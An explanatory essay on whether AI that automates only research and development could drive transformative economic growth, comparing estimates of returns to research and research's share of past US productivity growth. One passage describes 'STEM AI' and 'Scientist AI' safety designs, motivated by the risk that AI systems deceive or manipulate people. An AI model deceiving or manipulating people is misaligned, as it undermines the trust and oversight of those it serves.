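# Whether automating research and development alone could drive transformative economic growth

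## The question, and what "research alone" means

Research and development (R&D) is the work of finding new knowledge and turning it into new products and methods. Economists count it among the main sources of long-run growth, because a better method lets the same workers and machines produce more. As AI systems take on more of this work, growth economists have begun to ask what would happen if AI took over research while people went on doing everything else. Growth might rise only modestly, surge for some years and then fall back, or rise about tenfold, as it did with the Industrial Revolution.

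Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of AI systems working in parallel at 10 to 100 times human speed. Suppose such a data centre exists, does only science, and designs a battery at a third of today's cost. People then do the rest. A manager decides whether to build the factory, builders pour the foundations, a safety inspector approves the cells, and electricians install the batteries house by house. When the data centre delivers a better design a week later, the same people have to deal with that one too.

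A large number of AI scientists is plausible. In their review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, since updated), Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity has doubled roughly every ten months for six years.

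### Output, productivity and growth rates

Output is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. It is called gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world. Output depends on labour, capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and technology, which is what people know about how to use the other two. If a bakery gives each baker a second oven, each baker can make more loaves. This is capital deepening, an increase in capital per worker. A recipe that yields more loaves from the same ovens and hours raises total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined capital and labour.

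The standard bookkeeping for growth in output per worker is

growth in output per worker = TFP growth + α × growth in capital per worker,

where α is capital's share of income, about 0.4 in the United States. If TFP grows by 1 percent a year and capital per worker by 2 percent, output per worker grows by 1.8 percent. Nobody observes TFP directly. Statisticians subtract the contributions of capital and labour from output growth and call the remainder TFP, so it picks up good management and practical experience as well as inventions.

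Research raises TFP, and capital deepening follows because a richer economy invests more. Once capital per worker grows as fast as output per worker, the equation implies that output per worker grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by (1 − α). Each extra percentage point of TFP growth therefore eventually adds about 1.7 percentage points to growth in output per worker. In the research-alone case, the full effect takes time because people have to build the extra capital.

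Small differences in growth rates compound into very large ones:

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 5% | 14 years | 3.4 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 95 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 |

The other important concept in this debate is the elasticity of substitution, or sigma (σ), which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Left and right shoes have a sigma of zero, because extra left shoes are worth nothing without right shoes to match. Two brands of the same petrol have a sigma close to infinity. When sigma is below 1, plenty of one input cannot make up for a shortage of the other, and the scarce input becomes a bottleneck.

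*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) illustrates the difference with two equally important tasks, each starting at a level of 1. Machines improve one task enormously, while the other does not change. Total output is an average of the two, and sigma determines which kind of average.

| Sigma | One task improves 10-fold | 100-fold | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shoes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
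| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| Infinite (petrol) | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |

At a sigma of 0.5, unlimited improvement in half of the work at most doubles total output, and most of that gain comes from the first tenfold improvement. Pessimists about research alone tend to think the economy belongs in the upper half of this table, with research as the task that improves and the rest of the economy as the task that does not.

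### How much growth counts as transformative

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Jones sets the threshold at a tenfold rise in the rate of progress, because the Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate to between 10 and 20 times its level before 1700. This threshold applies to whatever outcome a field of research aims to improve, such as survival time with a given cancer, and not necessarily to GDP, so a field can meet it while overall economic growth barely rises.

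*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, uses a threshold of 30 percent annual growth in gross world product. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had used a threshold of 20 to 30 percent for transformative AI. Both are roughly ten times the current growth rate. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, so a tenfold increase in that growth rate would bring it to 20 percent.

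Tenfold rises in growth have precedents. In the historical series that Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The early numbers are rough, and the last step took five centuries, whereas in the AI scenarios the next one happens within decades.

Davidson calls any growth above 30 percent a year "explosive", but growth theorists often use the word more strictly, for growth whose rate keeps rising so that the model reaches infinite output in finite time. For example, if an economy doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. An economy growing at a steady 30 percent never reaches infinite output. No economist expects infinite output. A model that produces it has left out some limit, and the practical question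 is how far growth gets before that limit takes effect.

Trammell and Korinek instead define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth. By that definition, AI that does only research is not transformative, however fast the economy grows, because production still needs people. Two economists can therefore expect the same growth but disagree about whether automating research alone would be "transformative".

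An increase in growth well short of tenfold would still be large. Jones calls an acceleration from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year "economically meaningful", and over 150 years it would make people about 50 times as rich as they are now. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, concedes that a technology able to automate all of R&D, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. That would be the fastest sustained growth any rich country has seen in generations, but still well below 20 percent.

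### Three versions of "research alone"

The official definition of R&D comes from the Frascati Manual, a handbook for national statisticians published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The manual defines R&D as creative and systematic work that adds to knowledge or devises new applications for it. It divides this work into basic research, applied research and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make new or better products and processes. Building and testing a prototype normally counts as R&D, but routine production does not.

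"AI does the research" can mean taking over all of this or only a part, and the trial of a new drug in patients shows how much depends on the choice:

| Version | What AI does | Who runs the clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | Reads the literature, forms hypotheses, designs experiments, writes code, analyses results | People. AI drafts the plan and analyses the data |
| All research | The thinking and the laboratory experiments, through robots | People. AI has already tested the drug in cells and animals |
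| Research and development | Prototypes and trials as well | AI. People still take the drug and decide whether to approve it |

The Frascati Manual counts drug trials before approval as R&D, but counts trials after approval only when they bring a further scientific or technological advance. Yet under two of the three versions, people still run the pre-approval trials. Even where AI runs them, they still involve months of waiting for patients to get better or worse.

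Epoch AI went through 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and guessed that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for 6 of them, including only one of the five most important. Handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes all need hands or robots. But the count probably understates how much automating only the thinking would cover, because Epoch AI also marked "plan and direct studies" as needing more than abstract reasoning. That task mostly demands coordination over long periods, which an AI system could in principle supply from a data centre.

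The growth estimates depend on which version is used. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model AI that performs only cognitive tasks. (This is Charles Jones, not Benjamin Jones, who wrote the paper on AI in R&D.) In their most extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, but nearly all of that comes from AI doing ordinary cognitive work across the economy. Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent, because physical tasks limit how much research can speed up. They call this a likely lower bound, because the model stops at 2030 and leaves out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

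Trammell and Korinek instead let machines substitute for people throughout R&D, and their conclusion is much less certain. They think automating R&D is more likely than automating production to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but also more likely to have a truly explosive one.

Some AI safety researchers have proposed limiting AI to science for reasons unrelated to growth. In 2020 Evan Hubinger described "STEM AI", which developers would train only on mathematics, science and engineering, avoiding data about people. A system that knows little about human minds should be less able to deceive or manipulate them. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would build theories to explain observations and answer questions with honest degrees of uncertainty, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. Both designs are closest to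 the thinking-only version. If governments or companies adopted one of them as the main form of advanced AI, research alone would be a policy, and people would keep doing production work that machines could have done.

### What AI leaders, economists and the public expect

Several heads of AI companies expect AI to do the most good through research. Epoch AI, which thinks most of the value will come from automating ordinary work, collected their statements to argue against them. Three of the five benefits that Amodei lists in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* are research advances in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of AI curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI is more moderate. He thinks AI may seep into every corner of the economy, as the transistor did, but still expects its effect on scientific progress to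 "surpass everything else".

These statements are about benefits, which are not the same as GDP. A cure for a common cancer could be worth more to people than several points of growth, yet hardly show up in GDP. Amodei also asks which other factors become limiting once intelligence is abundant, as the sceptical economists do.

Forecasts of growth itself are far below the transformative range. Davidson cites an older survey of economists in which every respondent thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average below 5 percent a year until 2100. The survey gave respondents no information about advanced AI, so it is weak evidence of what they would expect if AI took over research.

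A newer poll, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, fills the gap with answers from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the yearly change in real US GDP between the beginning of 2025 and the beginning of 2030, and between 2045 and 2050. They answered once based on their own view of AI progress and once for each of three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030.

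The median economist's overall forecast was growth of 2.5 percent a year in both periods, close to the recent trend. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Assuming that scenario, their median forecast for the late 2040s was 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent range from 1 to 7 percent, and the AI experts' median was 5.3 percent.

That scenario goes well beyond research. In it, AI creates game-changing technologies on its own and runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots outpace people at nearly all household and industrial tasks. The median forecast of 3.5 percent for such a world suggests that most economists would expect even less from research alone. However, the scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to guess how far firms and governments would let it. A low forecast may therefore reflect an expectation of slow adoption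 more than doubt about the value of automated research. The sample also deserves some caution, because about 3 percent of the 4,866 invited experts completed the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average.

The American public seems to expect somewhat more, at least in the short run. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would manage each of eight cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it, how large the productivity gains would be, whether it would replace workers or assist them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job. Respondents did not have to name a growth rate, but their median answers, when entered into the economists' model, imply a GDP about 8 percent higher in 2030 than without AI. The figure therefore depends on the model as much as on the public's answers, and the model gives research only a minor role.

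By contrast, the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's poll agreed that faster science had the most potential of all the ways AI could add to GDP growth. Among all respondents, those whose growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth tended to cite scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh an ageing population, political conflict and everything else that slows an economy.

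## How research becomes growth

The battery design from the data centre is an idea, like a recipe. Every bakery in the world can use the same recipe at once, whereas an oven or a baker can be in only one bakery at a time. Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else.

A bakery owner can double output by opening a second shop with the same number of bakers and ovens, using the same recipe. Doubling labour and capital therefore doubles output even if technology stays the same, and more than doubles it if the recipe also improves. Since both shops can use the same recipe, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas for ovens it depends on the number per baker.

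Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). Firms in his model pay for research because a patent lets them charge for a new design, so growth comes from decisions inside the economy. The growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. If a thousand researchers produce growth of 1 percent a year, ten thousand produce 10 percent a year indefinitely. In this model, automating research would be enough to drive transformative growth.

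Charles Jones pointed out in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that American data contradict the prediction that more researchers produce faster growth. The number of researchers had risen enormously, while growth had stayed about the same. Jones kept Romer's assumption that ideas are nonrival, but let further progress become harder as technology advances. Romer had allowed for this possibility, calling it an empirical question whether research opportunities would peter out.

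### The idea production function

Most of the later literature works with one equation, the idea production function:

growth rate of technology = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology (usually TFP), R is research effort, and θ is a constant that depends on the units. Economists first used the equation for whole economies. As *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) recounts, they have since applied it to particular technologies, including computer hardware, agriculture and medicine.

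Lambda (λ) measures how much a larger research effort increases growth at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. In practice, two laboratories may work on the same molecule, or ten teams may have to wait for one result, which makes λ less than 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling growth takes four times the effort.

Beta (β) measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology improves. A β of zero, with λ at 1, gives Romer's model. At a β of 1, a fixed research staff adds the same amount to technology every year. Technology might go from 100 to 102 to 104, so the percentage growth rate slowly falls. When β is above 1, the yearly additions also shrink. At a β of 3.1, each doubling of technology multiplies the effort needed to sustain a given growth rate by 2^3.1, or about 8.6.

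The equation also shows what steady growth requires. Write g_R for the growth rate of research effort and g_A for the growth rate of technology. Rising effort pushes g_A up at the rate λ × g_R, and advancing technology pulls it down at the rate β × g_A. Growth holds steady only when the two cancel out:

λ × g_R = β × g_A, so g_A = (λ/β) × g_R = r × g_R

The ratio r, called the returns to research, equals the percentage by which technology eventually rises if research effort permanently increases by 1 percent.

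Steady growth in technology therefore depends on how fast research effort grows, while the amount of effort affects only the level of technology. If the number of researchers rises tenfold and then stays constant, technological growth speeds up at first but then drifts back towards zero. As long as people do the research, effort can grow faster than the population only while the share of people in research keeps rising. Economists call these models "semi-endogenous" because research produces the growth, but something outside the model, usually population growth, sets its long-run rate.

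### Estimates of the returns to research

The best-known estimate comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* For the economy as a whole, they divide US investment in research and other intellectual property by the wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree to get an "effective number of researchers", which covers laboratory equipment and computing as well as people. This number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has stayed flat or declined.

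Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. With λ set to 1, the equation implies that research productivity falls β times as fast as technology grows. Between 1930 and 2015, American research productivity fell by about 5.1 percent a year while technology grew by about 1.6 percent. The ratio of these rates gives a β of about 3.1, and therefore an r of about 0.32. At that value of r, permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise the level of technology by about 25 percent.

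Industries differ widely. The figures below come from a robustness check in which Bloom and colleagues assume wages grow 1 percentage point a year faster, so measured effort grows more slowly. That change alone lowers the economy-wide β from 3.1 to 2.5.

| Field | Period | Years for research productivity to halve | β | r (if λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 17 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
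| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | 12 | 0.2 | 5 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | 26 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Corn, first measure of effort | 1969–2009 | 8 | 6.4 | 0.16 |
| Corn, second measure of effort | 1969–2009 | 13 | 3.8 | 0.26 |

Chips are unusual because their r is high, at 5, even though research productivity has fallen as fast there as almost anywhere. Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but chips improved so much over those decades that the extra effort is small relative to the gain. Trammell and Korinek warn that this estimate assumes chipmakers borrowed nothing from advances in other industries. High returns in chips and software matter for the wider argument because better computing can run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds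 this feedback into a growth model.

Part of the fall in research productivity may come from changes in who does research rather than from ideas becoming harder to find. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that the average researcher has become less able as the profession has expanded. The share of American workers with a college degree rose from about 10 percent in 1960 to about 37 percent in 2017, so research now recruits from a much larger and less selective pool.

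Nobody measures research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs had earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed, while graduates who moved into research had earned about 20 percent more than those who never did. This suggests that people on the margin of research are less able than the typical researcher but more able than the typical graduate in other work. Pay among graduates also became more unequal as colleges expanded, as one would expect if the newcomers were less able than earlier graduates. Using a model, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. An appendix to the later version (2026) puts the fall at 52.6 percent by 2021.

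If researchers' ability halved, research effort adjusted for ability grew by only about 1.4 percent a year, while the number of researchers grew by 2.6 percent. With TFP growth of 1.5 percent, the adjustment raises r from 0.58 to 1.08, a factor of about 1.85. Trammell and Korinek give an adjusted value of about 3/5, which is roughly Bloom and colleagues' 0.32 multiplied by the same factor. The unadjusted values differ because 0.58 is based on the number of researchers since 1960 and 0.32 on spending since 1930.

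The size of the adjustment depends on the strong assumption that the whole rise in pay inequality among graduates reflects differences in ability. If employers just began to pay their best workers more, the model overstates the decline. Patents offer some independent support for the decline. Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations early in their careers than the 1980s cohort, after adjusting for the year of the patent. But Ekerdt and Wu note that newcomers may also have more to learn before they reach the frontier. In that case, some of the apparent fall in ability is due to ideas getting harder to find.

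### What a tenfold rise in research effort would do

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3.1 and TFP grows by 1 percent a year. AI then multiplies research effort by ten overnight. Growth jumps to 10 percent at once, which meets the tenfold threshold for transformative growth if TFP is the measure. But technology now advances quickly, and every advance makes the next one harder. If effort stays at its new level, growth after t years is

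10 percent / (1 + 3.1 × 0.10 × t)

After ten years the denominator is 4.1 and growth has fallen to about 2.4 percent. The table also shows a case where growth falls more slowly because effort keeps rising by 3.1 percent a year after the jump, just enough to sustain the original 1 percent growth. The last column compares this case with one where effort rises by 3.1 percent a year without the jump.

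| Years after the jump | Growth if effort stays level | Growth if effort keeps rising 3.1% a year | Technology relative to the path with no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.9% | 4.4% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 2.9% | 1.5 |
| 25 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Eventually | 0% | 1.0% | 2.1 |

Technology ends up 10^0.32, or about 2.1, times as advanced as it would have been, but its growth rate returns to the old value. Economists call this a level effect. Once people have built the additional capital that better technology makes worthwhile, output per worker is about 3.4 times as high as it would have been. That enormous gain in living standards would be spread over half a century or more.

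Higher returns make the surge larger and longer. With r at 3/5, growth is still 3.8 percent after ten years of constant effort, and the lasting gain is a factor of 4. With r at 1.08, growth is 5.2 percent and the lasting gain is a factor of 12, though growth still fades in both cases.

Research effort must keep rising to sustain 10 percent growth. At a β of 3.1, effort has to jump tenfold and then grow by roughly a third every year. Fitting a century of technological progress at the old pace into ten years would require effort to reach about 220 times its original level.

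*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts an increase of this kind. It argues that global research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI's contribution rivals the human one, total research effort would start to grow at close to AI's pace. If the number of virtual researchers that the world's chips can run kept doubling every ten months, it would rise about 4,000-fold in a decade, far more than the 220-fold required. The disagreement with the level-effect view is therefore largely about whether research effort jumps once or keeps growing, and whether a virtual researcher adds as much as a human one.

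### How much weight the estimates can bear

Historical data constrain the ratio of λ to β much more tightly than either number alone. Trammell and Korinek point out that the estimate by Bloom and colleagues is consistent with both being high or both being low. The size of the surge depends heavily on which is true. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.55, r is still 0.32, but the tenfold rise in effort lifts growth to only 3.2 percent at first, and a tenfold rise in growth would take a hundred times the effort. The lasting gain is still a factor of 2.1. Historical data are therefore more useful for estimating the eventual level of technology than how quickly it would be reached.

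Since TFP also reflects things other than research, any error in attributing its growth to research carries over into r.

All these estimates describe human research, and machines may differ in ways that raise r. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons:

- Human researchers come as separate brains that exchange information slowly. A larger budget for AI could instead buy one larger, better connected system, which would waste less effort and so raise λ.
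- If discovery consists partly of combining existing ideas, people may find it harder over time because they can hold only a few ideas in mind. A large model could consider bigger combinations, which would lower β.
- Developers can copy their best system, so expanding the workforce need not dilute its quality. This makes the ability-adjusted estimates of r the more relevant ones for AI.

They also describe an opposing effect, which is that some improvements come only from using a technology, as when a manufacturer learns from faults in batteries it has already sold. In those cases, AI researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy to generate the information they need. There are no reliable estimates of the size of any of these effects, so the human estimates are a reasonable starting point but a poor basis for ruling out an r above 1.

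Data on individual companies raise a different doubt, about whether ideas have become harder to find at all. A study of American firms' patents over 45 years, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), found that patents per unit of research input have been rising. Firms that produce more patents still become more productive, and that link has stayed fairly steady. Patents vary greatly in importance, so a rising count could hide a fall in the number of major advances. But *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without using patent counts. It found that the effect of research spending on a firm's own TFP rose sharply in US Census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018.

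These findings are compatible with flat economy-wide growth if firms increasingly make one another's products obsolete. A company that overtakes its rival gains a lot from its research, but the economy gains only the improvement over the rival's product. *The Rising Returns to R&D* finds evidence of faster obsolescence and stronger technological rivalry. Automated research might then produce many inventions whose benefits to one firm are largely offset by losses to its competitors.

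The main theoretical alternatives to Jones's model are "fully endogenous" models, in which a constant research effort can sustain constant growth forever. Romer's was the first. Later versions had to explain why the growth rate stayed flat as the number of researchers rose, and Trammell and Korinek describe two ways of doing so.

The growth rate may have a ceiling. If experiments have to be done one after another, each additional researcher helps less, and eventually adding more barely helps at all. Automation could then raise the growth rate permanently, but only up to the ceiling. We can't tell much from the past century about how high that ceiling is, though if the growth rate has stayed flat because the economy is already near it, the remaining gain is small. Machines might also raise the ceiling by working together better than people do.

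The other explanation is creative destruction. An innovator earns profits only until someone produces a better version. If inventions arrive too quickly, none stays ahead long enough to repay its cost, and firms cut back on research. In one such model, an invention must pass through two stages, and AI speeds up only one of them. Inventions from that stage then displace the earlier work sooner, investment in the other stage falls, and overall growth slows. This limit comes from the need for profit, so it would restrict research funded by governments or charities less.

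## How much of past growth came from research

Most of the estimates of r above are too high if research causes only part of TFP growth. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this argument in the 2025 Epoch AI essay on broad automation. They calculate that research produced only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity (output per hour worked) since 1988.

### The case for a fifth

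Erdil and Barnett start from official figures showing that US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, with TFP growth supplying about 0.8 percentage points of that. Government statisticians attribute about 0.2 of those 0.8 points to privately funded research. For government-funded research, Erdil and Barnett use an estimate from *The Returns to Government R&D* by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), which put its contribution at a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. On these figures, research explains 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or 21 percent of labour productivity growth.

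Capital deepening supplied about half of the 1.9 points. Erdil and Barnett attribute most of the remaining TFP growth to sources other than formal research, such as better management, workers' learning by doing, and the spread of methods from leading firms to the rest.

They also compare elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. The elasticity is about 0.6 for American labour as a whole, which they think is about five times the figure for research. That implies about 0.12 for research. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. AI that does ordinary work should therefore add far more output than AI that does only research.

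A dollar spent on research labour buys roughly four times as much output as a dollar spent on labour of all kinds. One percent more research labour brings a fifth of the gain from one percent more labour of all kinds, at a twentieth of the cost. Broad automation still raises output more in total because there is so much more ordinary work to automate.

### Checking the figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) release gives nearly the same picture for a slightly longer period:

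| Source of growth in output per hour, 1987–2024 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour worked | 0.9 |
| – including firms' own research, counted as capital | 0.1 |
| Changes in the age and education of the workforce | 0.3 |
| TFP | 0.9 |
| – including spillovers from private research | 0.2 |
| Total (the parts add to 2.1 because of rounding) | 2.0 |

Research appears twice in this table, and Erdil and Barnett count only the second entry, the 0.2 points within TFP. When a drug company develops a treatment and a competitor studies it to make a better one, the first company's earnings from its drug are the direct return on its research, and the competitor's gain is a spillover. Statisticians already count the first company's research as capital, so the TFP entry covers only spillovers. Adding the direct return raises research's total to about 0.5 points, or a quarter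 of productivity growth.

The figure for spillovers is also partly assumed. The Bureau calculates it by multiplying the yearly increase in the stock of private research by an assumed return of 30 percent, according to its *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012). It bases that rate on a large group of studies of firms, industries and individual projects.

Erdil and Barnett support their estimate by pointing to how Americans invest. Capital deepening supplied 50 percent of productivity growth and private research 10 percent. Spending follows the same five-to-one ratio, with about $5 trillion a year going to capital and $1 trillion to private research. But the 10 percent consists entirely of spillovers, which a firm has no reason to consider when it sets its research budget, so the match may just be a coincidence.

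The estimate for government research depends on one unusually careful study. Fieldhouse and Mertens examined every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They picked out changes that were largely unexpected and had no evident link to the state of the economy, and tracked what happened to TFP. When non-defence budgets rose enough to enlarge the stock of government research by 1 percent, TFP eventually rose by about 0.2 percent, though the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Some of that increase came from schools, roads and utilities that state and local governments built in the meantime. The research alone raised TFP by about 0.11 percent. They could not reliably detect any effect from defence research.

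In the December 2025 version of the paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens lower their estimate of government research's share of postwar TFP growth from a quarter to a fifth. This hardly affects Erdil and Barnett's total, because the contribution since 1990 is still 0.19 points a year. A bigger worry is that the result becomes much less certain when Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out the space race years of the late 1950s and early 1960s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was more cautious in 2012 and assumed a spillover return of only 10 percent on public research, which would put its contribution below 0.1 points.

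### Investment that follows invention

A more basic objection is that the 0.9 points the statisticians assign to capital also depend on new technology. A bakery that keeps buying the same ovens gains less from each one, and at some point another oven isn't worth its price. A better recipe or a better oven makes it worth investing again. In standard growth theory, capital deepening would eventually stop without new technology, so crediting it separately understates what research contributed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that when technical progress makes better capital possible, growth accountants attribute the whole gain to investment.

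Computers are the clearest case. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, information-processing equipment accounts for 0.3 of the 0.9 points. The amount of computing equipment in American businesses grew by 14.3 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, while the amount of buildings and other structures grew by 1.5 percent a year. Statisticians count a faster computer as a larger amount of equipment, so much of what they record as investment was progress in chip design.

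The correction uses the long-run rule, which divides TFP growth by (1 − α). With α at 0.4, research's contribution rises from 0.4 to 0.67 percentage points, or from 21 to 35 percent of productivity growth. Including the direct returns to private research would bring the share to a little over 40 percent, although this may count some research capital twice.

Capital still made some contribution of its own. If investment had merely kept pace with technology, capital would have grown as fast as output. It actually grew about 0.4 percentage points a year faster, which by the same formula explains roughly 0.3 points of productivity growth. The remaining 0.6 points of capital's contribution were a response to better technology and a better-educated workforce.

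The objection weakens Erdil and Barnett's comparison of research with ordinary labour less, because extra workers also make more machines worth buying. Once capital has adjusted, the elasticity of output with respect to labour rises from 0.6 to 1, and with respect to research from 0.12 to 0.2, so the elasticity for labour is still five times as large.

### High returns and small contributions

A firm captures only part of the value of its research, so firms do less of it than would be best for the economy. Low spending is therefore weak evidence that research has little value. Economists measure that value by the social return, the yearly gain to the whole economy from each dollar of research capital.

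Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the social return on non-defence government research at 140 to 210 percent, while the Congressional Budget Office puts the return on public infrastructure at 12.4 percent. For private research, Fieldhouse and Mertens cite Nicholas Bloom and others, who used changes in tax incentives to estimate a return of 55 percent. They also cite Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, who estimate 67 percent for public and private research together. The 67 percent figure is weak evidence here because Jones and Summers derive it from the economy's growth rate, so they have to assume how much of that growth research caused.

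A return of 170 percent is consistent with a contribution of only 0.2 points a year because the stock of non-defence government research is small, averaging 3.9 percent of GDP. If it grows by 3 percent in a year, the increase is worth about 0.12 percent of GDP, and at a return of 170 percent that raises output by 0.2 percent. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* estimates that American productivity would be 0.2 to 0.4 percent higher after seven years or more if Congress provided all the research money it authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to support chipmaking and science. That would be an excellent use of the money but would barely raise the growth rate.

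For private research, the high social returns are in line with the official figure. Fieldhouse and Mertens use an ordinary return on capital of 7 percent and assume that government research loses 16 percent of its value each year. If business research loses value at the same rate, a firm needs a gross return of about 23 percent to make a project worthwhile. They estimate that private research has a social return of 56 percent, which leaves about 33 percent for everyone else, close to the 30 percent the Bureau assumes.

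Spillovers therefore give little reason to raise research's share of past growth, but they do suggest that more research would be very valuable. Erdil and Barnett conclude from them that companies will mostly deploy AI on other work, because companies capture so little of the benefit of research. That is a reasonable prediction about the market, but it doesn't apply to the research-alone case, where AI does the research by assumption.

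The gains would still depend on the kind of research. Basic research gets 34 cents of each dollar the government spends on non-defence research, compared with 6 cents of each private research dollar. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest this is one reason government research has larger spillovers. If companies used AI researchers mainly to improve their own products, the gains might be closer to the 56 percent than the 170 percent.

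### Why Charles Jones finds a larger share

Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, credits research with about half of the growth in American GDP per person, which has averaged about 2 percent a year since 1950. Jones attributes 0.5 percentage points of that growth to education, 0.2 to a larger share of people working, and 1.3 to total factor productivity. Of the 1.3 points, he attributes 0.3 to better use of people's abilities, mainly because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, and 1.0 to new ideas. About 0.7 of the 1.0 reflects a rising share of people doing research, and 0.3 reflects population growth, which adds researchers even when their share stays the same.

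Older versions of this accounting gave higher estimates. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, attributed 80 percent of recent growth to rising education and research intensity. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, attributed more than three quarters of growth since 1950 to the same two factors. They treated all of TFP as the stock of ideas, with no allowance for management or better use of talent.

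The disagreement is not about the data. Jones measures capital relative to output, and since that ratio has been steady, capital gets no separate credit. His TFP figure already includes the investment that new technology brings about. The 0.8 points in Erdil and Barnett's calculation become 1.3 when divided by 0.6, which is exactly Jones's number. Applying each method to the same productivity growth of 1.9 percent shows where the gap opens:

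| Method | Points a year from research | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett: half of TFP growth, capital separate | 0.4 | 21% |
| The same, plus the investment that research brings about | 0.7 | 35% |
| Jones (2021): all TFP growth except 0.3 points | 1.0 | 54% |
| Fernald and Jones: all TFP growth | 1.3 | 70% |

The first step up, from 21 to 35 percent, is well founded in theory. The later steps depend on how much of TFP is attributed to research. Jones estimates this by subtracting what he can explain in other ways and assigning the rest to ideas. Anything he fails to subtract, such as improvements in management, is therefore counted as part of research's share. He calls the exercise "back-of-the-envelope" and says that the 0.3 points for the better use of talent are very uncertain.

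Erdil and Barnett's method, by contrast, understates research's share of growth, because it counts only research that appears in American statistics. The United States also benefits from research in Germany, Japan and China. Jones adds that starting a new firm arguably counts as research too, though statisticians mostly leave it out. Attributing between a third and a half of past growth to research seems most reasonable.

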